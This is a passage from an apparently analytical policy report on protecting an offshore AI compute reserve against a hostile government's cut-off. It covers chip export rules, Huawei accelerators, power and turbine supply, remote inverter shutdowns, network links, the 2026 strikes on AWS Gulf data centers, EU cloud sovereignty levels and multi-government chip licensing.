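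The BIS rule of November 2026 makes this harder. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it removes two of the ways to overcome the presumption for designers that are in certain countries or have parent companies there. These countries include China, Russia, much of the Middle East, and the five countries that now need licences for accelerators, including Malaysia. A new provision also requires a licence to deliver an advanced data-center chip anywhere in the world if its designer is neither approved nor authorized.

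Chip designers can be authorized only if they are headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly allied countries, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Israeli designers therefore face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. The law firm also reports that accelerators going to the United Arab Emirates now need a licence, with an exception for preapproved companies. This could affect deliveries to Stargate UAE.

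A Norwegian designer could qualify, but perhaps not for long. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for applying to become an approved designer. After that date, applicants may count as authorized for 180 days. An entrencher who controlled BIS could refuse the approval and let the 180 days run out. The foundry would then need a licence for every delivery to the host. Morrison Foerster notes that the Foreign Direct Product Rule still applies worldwide, so a different foundry would help only if it used no American technology.

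A host that wants its own design should therefore have a foundry make it and take delivery before any cut-off. Designing the chip takes two or three years and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is hard to justify for 100,000 chips. Buying 10,000 extra accelerators now would cost about $350 million at the reserve's average hardware cost and would replace more than three years of losses at 3% a year.

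### Chinese accelerators

China is the only country with a large supply of AI accelerators that doesn't depend on TSMC. Huawei is the leading designer, and SMIC, China's biggest foundry, makes its chips. Huawei announced the Ascend 950 series in September 2025, with a peak of about one quadrillion eight-bit operations a second. That is about 8,000 in total processing performance, the measure used in US export rules, compared with 16,000 for Nvidia's H100 and 54,000 for its B300. The host would need 200,000 Ascend 950s to match the raw performance of the reference reserve.

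These are Huawei's own figures for peak speed, and real performance also depends on factors such as memory speed. A chip running a finished model often spends longer reading data from memory than doing arithmetic. Huawei says the training version of the 950 has a memory speed of four terabytes a second, slightly more than the H100's, so the performance gap in running models may be smaller than the gap in TPP. Huawei also reported in 2025 that it had trained a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 older Ascend chips, which is reasonable evidence that a skilled team can train large models on them.

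Buyers outside China may not be able to get enough Huawei chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to Chinese customers. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main model, the 910C, in 2026. Even if Huawei met that target, the host would be asking for the equivalent of a third of a year's output while Chinese firms were short of chips themselves.

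SMIC has no EUV machines, so it makes its advanced chips with a DUV method. Hindustan Times reports that only about 40% of these chips work, compared with the usual 80%, so SMIC needs twice as many wafers for the same number of chips. It quotes a Bernstein analyst who says Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. Memory is another constraint. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, American rules of December 2024 restricted China's access to high-bandwidth memory to slow its development of advanced AI. Huawei now uses memory of its own design in the 950 series, but it isn't publicly known how much of it Chinese factories can make.

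Efficiency matters because the site has a fixed power supply. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in 2025 that Huawei's 384-chip system used about 2.3 times as much power per operation as Nvidia's comparable GB200 system. An owner who replaced Nvidia servers with Huawei ones might run out of electricity before filling the floor space. The engineers would also have to move their programs from CUDA to Huawei's software and fix whatever broke.

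Buying from Huawei can also provoke the United States. In May 2025 BIS warned that using certain Ascend chips could break American export law, because Huawei had probably used American technology without permission to develop or make them. A week later a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the statement within a day. A host that added Ascend chips while relations with Washington were good might therefore lose its supply of Nvidia chips, but it would have much less to lose after a full American cut-off.

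Using Huawei accelerators would make China a supplier government too. Only Huawei can write and sign their firmware, and Beijing could order the company to stop supplying parts, as it ordered Nexperia's Chinese unit to stop exports. If the entrencher governed China or could make a deal with its government, these chips would offer little protection. The owner should run them disconnected for months, as with the Nvidia chips.

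Using chips from both countries would still protect the reserve against either supplier government acting alone. If Nvidia chips provided two-thirds of its performance and Huawei chips one-third, the reserve would keep at least a third even if one government somehow disabled every chip from its country. But local staff would have to maintain two sets of spare parts and software, and they couldn't repair one kind of server with accelerators from the other.

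### How fast an unchanged reserve falls behind

If the performance of the leading cluster grows by a factor *g* each year, an unchanged reserve that once matched the leader has this share of its performance after *t* years, even if no chip ever fails:

*R*(*t*) = *g*^(−*t*)

At the 2.5-fold annual growth that Pilz and colleagues measured for 2019 to 2025, 6.4% is left after three years. More recent growth may be faster. Epoch AI found that site power doubled every ten months, which is 2.3-fold growth a year, compared with twofold in the data of Pilz and colleagues. If performance per watt kept improving at the 25% a year implied by those older data, performance would grow about 2.9-fold a year. This estimate is rough because it combines two datasets.

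| Years without new chips | Share of the leader at 2.5 times a year | Share at 2.9 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 34% |
| 2 | 16% | 12% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 4.1% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Wear adds little to this decline. If it caused a permanent loss of 3% a year, the share after three years at the older growth rate would be 5.8% instead of 6.4%. With a loss of 9% a year, it would be just under 5%. The reference reserve started at half the leader's performance, so its share would be half of each figure.

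To keep pace by growing 2.5-fold a year, a reserve of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have to add about 1.46 million in three years, a tenth of all the H100-equivalents that suppliers had delivered worldwide by late 2025. Spare accelerators, repairs and a few shipments from a friendly seller would provide far fewer. Within a year or two, a cut-off would therefore probably end any attempt to train models that rival the entrencher's.

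For running finished models, the memory in each server may matter more than the size of the leading cluster. An eight-chip H100 server has 640 gigabytes of accelerator memory. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each needs 1,000 gigabytes for its weights alone, so each copy would occupy two servers, and the reserve's 12,500 servers could run at most 6,250 copies at once. If good models keep getting larger, the reserve will run fewer copies, although users can often compress a model to half its size with some loss of accuracy.

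## Check the supply of power, cooling and network links

None of those copies can run without electricity and cooling. The governments that control these supplies often have no control over the chips, so an assessor needs a second list of suppliers, covering everything from the power station to the server and from the server to its users.

Electricity normally reaches a 150 MW site on a high-voltage line. Transformers lower the voltage, and switchgear (heavy switches and circuit breakers) divides the supply among the buildings. If the line fails, backup batteries last only a few minutes. Diesel generators then have to power the pumps and chillers as well as the servers, because densely packed servers soon overheat when the coolant stops moving. A site that cools by evaporation also needs water, about six million liters a day at the commonly cited average of 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour. Dry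 coolers use very little water but more electricity.

| Equipment | Main makers | Wait for a new order | Can the maker reach it remotely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | GE Vernova (US), Siemens Energy (Germany), Mitsubishi Power (Japan) | 3 to more than 5 years | Often, for monitoring and tuning |
| Smaller gas turbines | The same companies, Solar Turbines and Baker Hughes (US) | 18–36 months | Often, for monitoring and tuning |
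| Main transformers | Hitachi Energy (Japanese-owned, run from Switzerland), Siemens Energy, Hyosung (South Korea), TBEA (China) | About 2.5 years | Rarely, though some have connected sensors |
| Switchgear | Schneider Electric (France), ABB (Switzerland), Siemens (Germany) | About a year | Sometimes, through digital controls |
| Uninterruptible power supplies | Schneider Electric, Vertiv (US), Eaton (run from the US) | 6–12 months | Often, for monitoring |
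| Battery cells | CATL and BYD (China), LG (South Korea) | Several months | Sometimes, through the battery's control unit |
| Solar and battery inverters | Huawei and Sungrow (China), SMA (Germany) | Weeks to months | Usually, including updates |
| Diesel generators | Caterpillar and Cummins (US), Rolls-Royce (UK, made in Germany) | 1–2 years | Often, for monitoring |
| Chillers | Carrier and Trane (run from the US), Daikin (Japan) | 6–12 months | Often, for monitoring |
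| Submarine cables | SubCom (US), ASN (France), NEC (Japan), HMN Tech (China) | 2–4 years | Rarely, since the owner's staff run them |

The transformer figure comes from the research firm Wood Mackenzie, which put the average wait at 128 weeks in mid-2025. The other figures, except those for turbines, are rough and vary with size.

A refusal to sell this equipment has no effect until something breaks. Transformers commonly last for decades, and a spare costs little compared with the chips. Two 80 MW transformers could power the whole site, so a third, at a few million dollars, would cover the loss of any one. Without a spare, one failure would halve the supply for more than two years.

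### How much fuel the site needs

Running at 150 MW all year takes 150 × 8,760 = 1,314,000 megawatt-hours, or 1.31 terawatt-hours (TWh). A gas-fired power station that is 50% efficient needs twice that much energy in fuel. A cubic meter of natural gas contains about 10 kilowatt-hours, so the site would burn about 263 million cubic meters a year, or 720,000 a day. At its average load of 90–120 MW, it would burn 158–210 million cubic meters a year.

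No data center can store that much gas, which would fill two or three large liquefied gas tankers a year. A gas-fired reserve therefore depends on the pipeline, the host country's storage and whoever supplies both.

Diesel is easier to store but runs out fast. The site needs 7,200 megawatt-hours to run at full load for 48 hours. A large generator gets a little under four kilowatt-hours from each liter, so the site would burn almost two million liters in that time. After that it would need about 30 tanker trucks of diesel a day. Running for 90 days would take almost 90 million liters.

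The owner can make the fuel last longer by switching off most of the chips. Running 10,000 accelerators takes about 15 MW, so the same two million liters would last 20 days. That would be enough to keep a few important models available while the host restored the grid.

### Turbines without their makers

A site that wants to generate its own power has to order turbines years in advance. In *5 year waits and rising costs*, Noble, who manages turbine research at the American Electric Power Research Institute, reports waits of more than five years for large turbines and 18–36 months for smaller ones. Noble also found that average prices rose from about $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months. At $3,000 per kilowatt, 150 MW would cost $450 million, about an eighth as much as the reserve's computing hardware.

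GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts of gas turbines in July 2026 and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). By late October it expected to end the year with at least 130 gigawatts under contract (dpa-AFX, 2026, *GE Vernova wächst weiter rasant*). Mitsubishi Power's delivery time is five years, according to S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). Siemens Energy seems quicker, with a wait of about three years according to EUCI, a training company for the power industry. That fits a report by S&P Global (2026) that Siemens Energy is booked out to 2028.

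These three companies control more than 70% of production, according to Energy Central's *AI-Driven Demand for Gas Turbines Risks a New Energy Crunch*. An American entrencher could command GE Vernova but would need help from Germany and Japan to close most of the market. Even then, a host could try Ansaldo in Italy or Doosan in South Korea. But order books are so full that any maker could put the host at the back of the queue without admitting to an embargo.

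A turbine already on site is much harder to stop. Siemens sold four large turbines for a power station in southern Russia under a 2015 contract that barred their use in Crimea, which was under EU sanctions. In July 2017 Siemens confirmed that someone had moved them there anyway. It sued in Moscow and lost, and the EU added the people and companies responsible to its sanctions list. The two Crimean power stations started their first units in October 2018 and reached their full output of about 940 MW in March 2019. A Russian company had built a similar Siemens model under licence, an advantage few other hosts would have.

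Refusing to service a turbine takes longer to have an effect. The blades and combustion parts of a large turbine typically need major work after about 25,000 hours, or three years of continuous running. The newspaper Kommersant reported that GE would stop servicing its turbines at Russian power stations in June 2023 because of American sanctions. No nationwide power shortage is known to have followed, but some of those turbines may only now be due for the overhauls that GE would have done.

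A dispute over one turbine also shows how hard it can be to tell a technical problem from a political decision. In June 2022 the Russian gas company Gazprom cut flows through the Nord Stream 1 pipeline to Germany to 40% of capacity. It blamed Canadian sanctions, which had held up a Siemens Energy compressor turbine in a Montreal workshop. Canada granted an exemption in July and the turbine reached Germany, but Gazprom never took it back. Gazprom cut flows to 20% in July and stopped them at the end of August. The sanctions had delayed the turbine, but Gazprom's refusal to take it back supports the German government's view that Gazprom's explanation was a pretext.

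### Inverters that stopped in 2024

An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses. Most inverters connect to their manufacturers' servers for monitoring and updates.

In November 2024, some Deye inverters in the United States stopped working and displayed a message saying they were not allowed there. Deye, a Chinese manufacturer, supplied the American market through a partner, Sol-Ark, and the affected units had apparently reached their owners by other routes. Deye attributed the shutdown to an automatic check of whether each device was authorized for its region. Reuters later reported that the inverters had been disabled from China but could not determine how many were affected or whether the shutdown had harmed the grid.

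The shutdown is well established, since Deye acknowledged the check. The motive appears to have been a commercial dispute over sales territory. The case matters to an assessor because equipment that people had paid for and installed stopped working when it failed its maker's authorization check. Nobody has shown that this happens with Nvidia's accelerators.

In May 2025 Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in Chinese-made inverters they took apart, and undocumented cellular radios in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Such a radio could let someone bypass the firewall an owner uses to block the maker's normal connection. That August, in a note obtained by Reuters, the US Federal Highway Administration warned of undocumented radios in some foreign-made inverters and battery control units.

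Nobody has published a technical report, named the makers or shown that anyone used the radios to interfere with equipment. The US Energy Department said such functions might not be malicious, and a maker might use one circuit board for several products. China's embassy in Washington rejected the claims as a smear. The evidence justifies opening a sample of inverters before buying them in bulk, but it does not establish that anyone plans to shut anything down.

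A reserve can be exposed to such a shutdown even if it has no inverters of its own. The industry group SolarPower Europe estimates that Chinese-made inverters control more than 200 gigawatts of Europe's solar capacity. Grid operators in continental Europe keep enough backup to cover a sudden loss of three gigawatts, so a coordinated shutdown on a sunny afternoon might black out the region around the reserve and leave the reserve running on diesel. Lithuania has barred manufacturers from countries it considers hostile, including China, from remotely controlling its larger solar, wind and battery installations.

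### Which entrencher could cut the power

Suppose the 100,000 H100s are in Norway and run on hydropower. A hostile US government could stop deliveries of chips and firmware but would have little control over the electricity. The reserve would need no imported fuel and would use less than 1% of the roughly 150 TWh that Norway generates each year. A hostile Chinese government could do almost nothing to the installed chips, but it could refuse to sell batteries and might be able to disable any Chinese inverters at the site.

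If the same chips had been in Germany in 2022, running on power from Russian gas, Moscow could have shut them down by cutting off the gas, even though Russia made none of their parts. The host could have bought gas elsewhere, as Germany did, but at a much higher price. A site with Huawei accelerators and Chinese batteries would give Beijing leverage over both the chips and the backup power.

### The links users need

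The network inside the site does not depend on anything outside it. The external links carry questions in and answers out, which takes little capacity when both are text. If each of the 12,500 servers produced 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second, at about four bytes each, the whole reserve would send out four gigabits a second. One pair of optical fibers can carry hundreds of times that.

Copying a model takes longer. A trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would take about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit link and 22 hours over a 100-megabit satellite link. A courier could also carry the model on a few disks.

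Having a few independent routes therefore matters more than having one very fast route. Norway has land cables to Sweden and submarine cables to Denmark and Britain, among others, so an outsider would have to cut or block several to isolate it. An island with two cables could lose both in one night. The C-Lion1 cable between Finland and Germany was damaged in November 2024, and a repair ship restored it within about ten days. Repairs to cables damaged in the Red Sea in February 2024 took months, partly because crews needed permission to work off Yemen during a war.

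Companies can also refuse to carry traffic. In March 2022 the American carriers Cogent and Lumen disconnected their Russian customers, but Russia stayed online because other carriers took over the traffic. ICANN, the California-based body that coordinates internet names, refused Ukraine's request to remove Russia's domains. An American entrencher might force ICANN to act against a reserve, but users could still reach the reserve through its numeric addresses or under a domain that the host country runs.

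If every foreign link went down, the site could still run and retrain any model saved on its disks. The host's ministries, hospitals and universities could use it over domestic lines, and visiting researchers could work there in person. Exiled institutions in other countries would lose access to the reserve, even though every chip still worked.

### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers

An entrencher who cannot cut off any of these supplies could attack the site instead. Iran attacked AWS data centers in the Gulf in 2026, the day after the United States and Israel started their war on Iran. AWS (2026) confirmed that drones directly struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that another drone damaged a facility in Bahrain by hitting close to it. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed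 responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military.

The strikes damaged the buildings and their power and cooling systems, and firefighting water caused more damage. At the first site, the fire department cut off both the mains supply and the generators, so backup power could not keep the site running.

AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate groups of data centers meant to back each other up. AWS's forecasts grew steadily worse.

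| Date in 2026 | State of the sites | AWS's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | One UAE zone on fire and without power | Several hours |
| 2 March | Second UAE zone and one Bahrain zone also down | At least a day |
| 30 April | Bahrain region unavailable, UAE region unreliable | Several months |
| 15 September | Data held only in Bahrain or only in the first UAE zone beyond recovery | No date, with more news on Bahrain in early 2027 |

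More than six months after the strikes, over 130 computing services were still disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain, and Amazon had restored only five in each country, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a republished Wall Street Journal report.

Bahrain lost its second zone in April. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reports that Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack but did not name the company, and that Amazon declined to comment. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran later claimed to have destroyed the hub with cruise missiles. That claim remains unconfirmed. AWS dates the damage in Bahrain to March and April.

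Splitting a reserve among nearby buildings would give limited protection. AWS designed its storage service to survive the loss of one zone, and the service kept working on 1 March until the second UAE zone failed about 17 hours after the first. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that standard recovery plans failed because two of the three zones were lost. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports that the zones in an AWS region are all within 100 km of each other, so a single campaign can reach all of them.

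The facilities in the Gulf were ordinary cloud sites, and AWS has not published how many servers survived. A 150 MW AI site would be a larger and more valuable target. Its guards and fences would keep out intruders but not drones, and transformers and cooling equipment are usually outdoors. Hindustan Times reports that UAE officials have considered underground data centers and drone defenses, but building underground would cost much more.

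Smaller attacks can also do serious damage. In April 2013, gunmen cut fiber-optic cables near the Metcalf substation in California and then shot at its transformers, disabling 17 of them. The utility avoided a major blackout by rerouting power, but repairs took 27 days. A data center supplied only by that substation would have had to run on diesel for most of that time or shut down.

Iran was already at war when it fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE. An entrencher at peace with the host country would risk starting a war by attacking, or at least uniting other countries against it, so it would probably try legal orders and supply cuts first. But the strikes may also deter companies elsewhere. Doug Madory, a network analyst, told the Journal that with data centers, as with ships in the Strait of Hormuz, "if you hit two, you scare the others off". So far the effect is mixed.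 OpenAI still hadn't signed its lease at the planned Abu Dhabi complex by September, but Amazon and Microsoft were going ahead with data centers in Saudi Arabia.

Most of Amazon's customers resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data that was still accessible. A reserve's owner can likewise keep copies of its models and data on disks in another country very cheaply. Replacing the computing capacity would be far harder, because the owner would have to find thousands of working servers elsewhere at short notice.

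## Test a combined cut-off and compare precautions

An entrencher who wanted to shut down the reserve would probably use several methods at once. The owner would then have to replace the vendor's staff, software and parts in the same week, while the host government came under pressure to close the site.

### The scenario

Suppose that an entrencher governs the United States and that the reserve is in Norway. Without warning, the entrencher orders American companies, and foreign companies that use American technology, to end all dealings with the reserve. Within five hours the vendors close the users' accounts, switch off every server they can reach and recall their staff. The reserve gets no more updates, spare parts, accelerators or power equipment.

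The result depends on these assumptions:

- Norway refuses to close the site, and nobody attacks it.
- The power grid and at least one network route keep working.
- The accelerators have no hidden off switch and need no licence, and no vendor has firmware ready that would disable them.
- The owners and users have their own copies of the models, data, drivers and firmware.
- Local engineers never get the rented servers working again. Large cloud firms often build their own security chips into their servers, and these can refuse software that the firm hasn't signed.
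- In the vendor-managed reserve, 40 local technicians need an hour per server to take over its controller and reinstall the software. That makes 12,500 hours of work, or about eight weeks.
- The self-run reserve permanently loses 3% of its accelerators a year. The vendor-managed one loses 9%, because its local staff have less experience of repairs.
- Nobody has stored spare accelerators, but technicians move working ones between servers and have enough of every other part.
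- The self-run reserve starts with half the performance of the leading cluster, which grows 2.5-fold a year.

| Accelerators able to work | Day 1 | Day 90 | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vendor-managed | 0 | 97,800 | 91,400 | 76,300 | 63,800 |
| Self-run | 100,000 | 99,300 | 97,000 | 91,400 | 86,100 |
| Self-run, as a share of the leader's performance | 50% | 40% | 19% | 2.9% | 0.4% |

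If the vendor-managed servers come back at an even rate over the eight weeks of repairs, that reserve loses only about 2% of the computing it would otherwise do in five years. But if the struggle at home is over in two months, it loses about half of the computing that could have mattered.

Some of the assumptions are much more important than others.

| If this happens instead | Result |
|---|---|
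| Norway obeys and closes the site | No accelerator runs in any of the three reserves |
| Every accelerator needs a 90-day licence, with evenly spread renewal dates | The self-run reserve falls to 50,000 on day 45 and to zero on day 90 |
| The vendor installs disabling firmware before the host cuts its link | The vendor-managed reserve may stay at zero |
| The self-run reserve loses 9% a year | It has 63,800 accelerators at year 5 |
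| 5% of mainboards also fail each year, and there are no spares | The self-run reserve can use about 78,000 accelerators at year 5 |
| Engineers rebuild half of the rented servers within a year | The rented reserve has 50,000 accelerators at year 1 and, losing 9% a year, 34,900 at year 5 |
| The grid fails for a month | The site runs for two days on stored diesel, or keeps 10,000 accelerators going for 20 days |

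Norway's decision changes the result most. If Norway gives in, the self-run reserve loses 100,000 accelerators at once, whereas tripling the failure rate leaves it with about 22,000 fewer after five years. Norway's decision is also the hardest assumption to test beforehand, since a government may not know what it will do until it has heard the threat. The licence has the next largest effect, and the owner can settle that assumption by reading the contract and running the chips disconnected.

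### What each precaution would buy

| Precaution | What it changes | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Local operation with offline software | Day 1 rises from zero to 100,000 | $30 million a year, for 150 staff at $200,000 each |
| Stored firmware and drivers | Makes it possible to rebuild the vendor-managed reserve by day 90 | Some disks and staff time |
| 1,250 spare mainboards | Year 5 rises from 78,000 to 86,100, if 5% of boards fail each year | Probably under $50 million |
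| 10,000 spare accelerators | Year 5 rises from 86,100 to 95,100 | $350 million |
| A second chip supplier for a third of the performance | Nothing in the main table, but a third survives if every Nvidia chip stops | A second set of software, parts and skills |
| Three host countries | Two-thirds survives if one host gives in | Two more sites to staff and guard |
| Own power station | Nothing in the main table, since the grid keeps working | $450 million, plus fuel |

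Local operation is the best value because it would cost less than 1% of the hardware's price each year, and without it the other precautions do little for a rented reserve. Storing copies of the software costs so little that there is no good reason not to do it, but somebody has to test the copies by rebuilding a few servers from them.

Cheap parts whose failure could idle many accelerators, such as mainboards and pump controllers, make better spares than accelerators do. Spending $350 million on 10,000 spare accelerators leaves the reserve with 9,000 more working chips at year five, at about $39,000 each, which is more than they cost new. If the owner installed the extra 10,000 from the start, about 94,700 would remain at year five, almost as many as if the spares had been kept in storage, and the reserve would have done 3% more computing. It would need another 15 MW of power and cooling.

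A second supplier protects against a command or licence that stops every chip from one country, which the scenario assumes doesn't exist. Using both Nvidia and AMD chips wouldn't help, because both companies are American. European chips are not a realistic alternative yet. Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026) notes that the EU produces less than 10% of the world's semiconductors and depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones, including AI chips. In practice the second supplier would probably be Huawei, and buying from it could end the host's American deliveries before any cut-off.

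Splitting a reserve among several host countries reduces the risk of losing all of it but not the expected loss. Suppose each host has a 20% chance of giving in (an invented figure) and decides independently. A reserve on one site then has a 20% chance of total loss. Split equally among three hosts, it has a 0.8% chance of total loss but a 49% chance of losing at least a third. On average, 80,000 of the 100,000 chips survive either way. Splitting therefore suits users who need some computing at all times, but it makes training one large model harder. The hosts may also not decide independently, because an entrencher could threaten all three on the same day, and the first to give in would make it harder for the others to refuse.

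A private power station ranks last among the precautions for a site on Norwegian hydropower. It would be more useful in a country whose grid depends on a hostile neighbor, but only if the fuel didn't come from that neighbor too. At the same price per kilowatt, a 15 MW plant would cost about $45 million and could keep 10,000 accelerators running.

### The EU's four sovereignty levels

A buyer who can't inspect a cloud operator may prefer to rely on an official label. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services sold to public bodies. These bodies would have to buy services at level 1 or higher, and at level 2 or higher for activities that a risk assessment finds relevant to public order. The Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out what a provider must do at each level.

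| Level | What the provider has to show | Levers it would block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its legal home, equipment and customer data are in the EU | Almost none, though the host's police can reach the site |
| 2 | Its staff and support are in the EU too, it has blocked harmful remote features in foreign software, and no foreign government or owner can disrupt the service | Remote commands and the recall of staff, if the safeguards hold against the provider's own parent company |
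| 3 | No foreign government or company controls it, unless the Commission has approved that country, and its staff are EU citizens | Orders that reach the provider through a foreign parent |
| 4 | The same without the exception for approved countries, and no foreign party controls the development or maintenance of its software | Withheld software updates |

Providers assess themselves for level 1, while independent auditors check the higher levels and review them every year. Even at level 1, a foreign-owned provider must show that its home country doesn't require it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has had such a rule since 2021. A government that learns of a flaw early could use it to break in.

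An American cloud firm's European subsidiary would probably aim for Level 2. The provider has to show that its owner cannot force it to obey foreign sanctions or embargoes, unless European or national law accepts them. It also needs a plan for replacing foreign software that another country restricts. Both requirements are sensible, and the plan would be useful in the scenario. However, if the parent company obeyed Washington anyway, the subsidiary would lose its label and might owe fines and compensation, but these penalties would not restart its servers.

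Level 3 would protect a reserve much better. A foreign country can win approval for its companies only if it has no measures that could compel a provider to degrade or disrupt its service. The United States would struggle to meet that condition, since it made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 nine days after the Commission published the proposal. Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said an American law on access to data also makes the stricter levels "difficult to reach" for American firms.

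No level guarantees a supply of accelerators, parts or electricity. The annexes exclude hardware from the assessment of suppliers, so a level 4 provider could run entirely on Nvidia servers as long as they were in the EU. The annexes do cover software, which the EU law they cite defines as the part of a system that consists of computer code. That seems to include Nvidia's drivers, and probably its firmware. If auditors read level 4 strictly, no service that depends on Nvidia's closed code could qualify. They might instead treat that code as part of the hardware, in which case the highest label would not cover software that only Nvidia can change.

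The levels also don't cover many reserves. A ministry that runs its own machines isn't selling a cloud service. Norway is outside the EU, although it belongs to the European Economic Area, and the Commission has marked the proposal as relevant to that area. According to Mondaq, the Commission estimates that only 1% of public services need level 4. Techzine's *EU cloud plans in CADA are ambitious, but spare the US* notes that "disproportionate costs" could justify staying with an American provider, and that only 15 of 120 points in a tender exist purely to favor European suppliers.

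The proposal is not yet law. Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, the members of the European Parliament leading work on it, presented a draft report on 11 November 2026, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). They warned that the Commission's version could allow "label shopping" and "sovereignty washing". techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* says their changes would extend the levels to critical activities of private companies in sectors such as energy and health, and replace national lists of sectors with a common one. The draft is not Parliament's final position. Key4biz's *Cloud e AI, la bozza di relazione congiunta all'Europarlamento* gave 1 December as the date for the committees' debate, and Mondaq says the EU aims to adopt the final law in late 2027.

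The European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2* describes a companion proposal to reduce the risks from foreign technology suppliers across 18 critical sectors. The proposal might keep suspect equipment out of a data center, but it wouldn't supply a replacement accelerator.

### Requiring several governments to agree

If future accelerators need licences to run, the owner's safety will depend on who can refuse one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a sequel to the ARIA proposal for tamper-proof chips, proposes letting a chip run on a licence from any one of several major governments. If an entrencher controlled one of these governments and refused to sign, the reserve would get its next licence from another.

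More generally, if *n* governments hold keys and a chip needs *k* signatures to run, it takes

*n* − *k* + 1

refusals to stop it. With five governments and one required signature, all five must refuse. With three required signatures, three refusals are enough. If the chip needs all five signatures, any one government can stop it.

Aarne and Petrie also describe that last arrangement, but for a different purpose. Their mutual veto would let each bloc disable much of the others' AI computing, so a country that was falling behind could use the threat to make the leader slow down or share its technology. For an offshore reserve, such a veto would be worse than a single keyholder, because an entrencher could come to power in any of the blocs and stop the chips alone. A buyer who hears that control of a chip is "shared" should therefore ask how many parties would have to refuse before the chip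 stopped working.

Updates to the chips' rules need the same scrutiny. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, all the approving governments sign each new set of rules, which expires after a fixed time, for example three months. If the governments can't agree on new rules, a majority can extend the old ones, so that no single government can use its veto as leverage. But if there were five governments and chips stopped when their rules expired, three governments could stop the reserve by refusing an extension, even if the other two were still issuing licences.

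Small countries such as Norway might also have no key, because Aarne and Petrie expect the approving governments to be major states or blocs. Norway would then depend on a friendly government that had one. Giving Norway its own key would end that dependence, since it could license its own chips forever. But the other governments would then be unable to stop those chips, and the United States might refuse to sell them on those terms.

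Everyone involved would also have to trust the lock. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs design it together and justify every choice, or that each bloc supply its own security processor for every chip. In the second version, the device could lock down whenever the two processors disagree. This makes it harder for one bloc to cheat secretly, but it offers less protection against sabotage, because a bloc that could make its own processor give wrong answers might be able to stop the chip.

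Manufacturing needs checks too. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors from each bloc watch the factories and that laboratories examine perhaps one finished device in a thousand. At that rate, the sample has a 63% chance of including at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. If 5,000 devices are compromised, a twentieth of the reserve, the chance is above 99%. These figures assume that the laboratory recognizes the fault in any compromised device it examines.

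Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that most methods by which governments could check each other's AI computing need years of research. But they think engineers could design and test one version of the secure processor in under two years and then add it to existing chips. They also note that inspectors could start visiting data centers and counting chips immediately if governments let them in.

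Shared control seems most useful when the alternative is a licence from one government. It would add nothing to the safety of today's H100s.

### Deterrence and American assurances

Host countries and their allies could also put pressure on an American entrencher. The Dutch government could stop ASML from servicing lithography machines in American chip factories, and South Korea could withhold high-bandwidth memory. The entrencher would then have trouble making new accelerators, perhaps within months if ASML stopped servicing the machines, but its existing clusters would keep running, as the reserve would. The threat should therefore worry a ruler who expects a long contest much more than one who expects to win quickly.

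Norway has no comparable control over chipmaking, so it would need an ally willing to act on its behalf. Acting would do the Netherlands serious economic harm, since ASML would lose American customers and could lose the light sources it builds in San Diego. Several governments could make the threat more believable by agreeing in advance how they would respond if a supplier disabled a reserve in any of their countries.

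The entrencher's companies would also lose customers, and that risk already influences American policy. In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, an October article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, Reiners (2026) writes that the Trump administration relaxed controls on Nvidia's sales to China in 2025. The administration reasoned that restrictions would hand the market to Huawei. Reiners adds that Chinese models with downloadable weights perform about as well as American ones and cost much less to run, so European users have an alternative.

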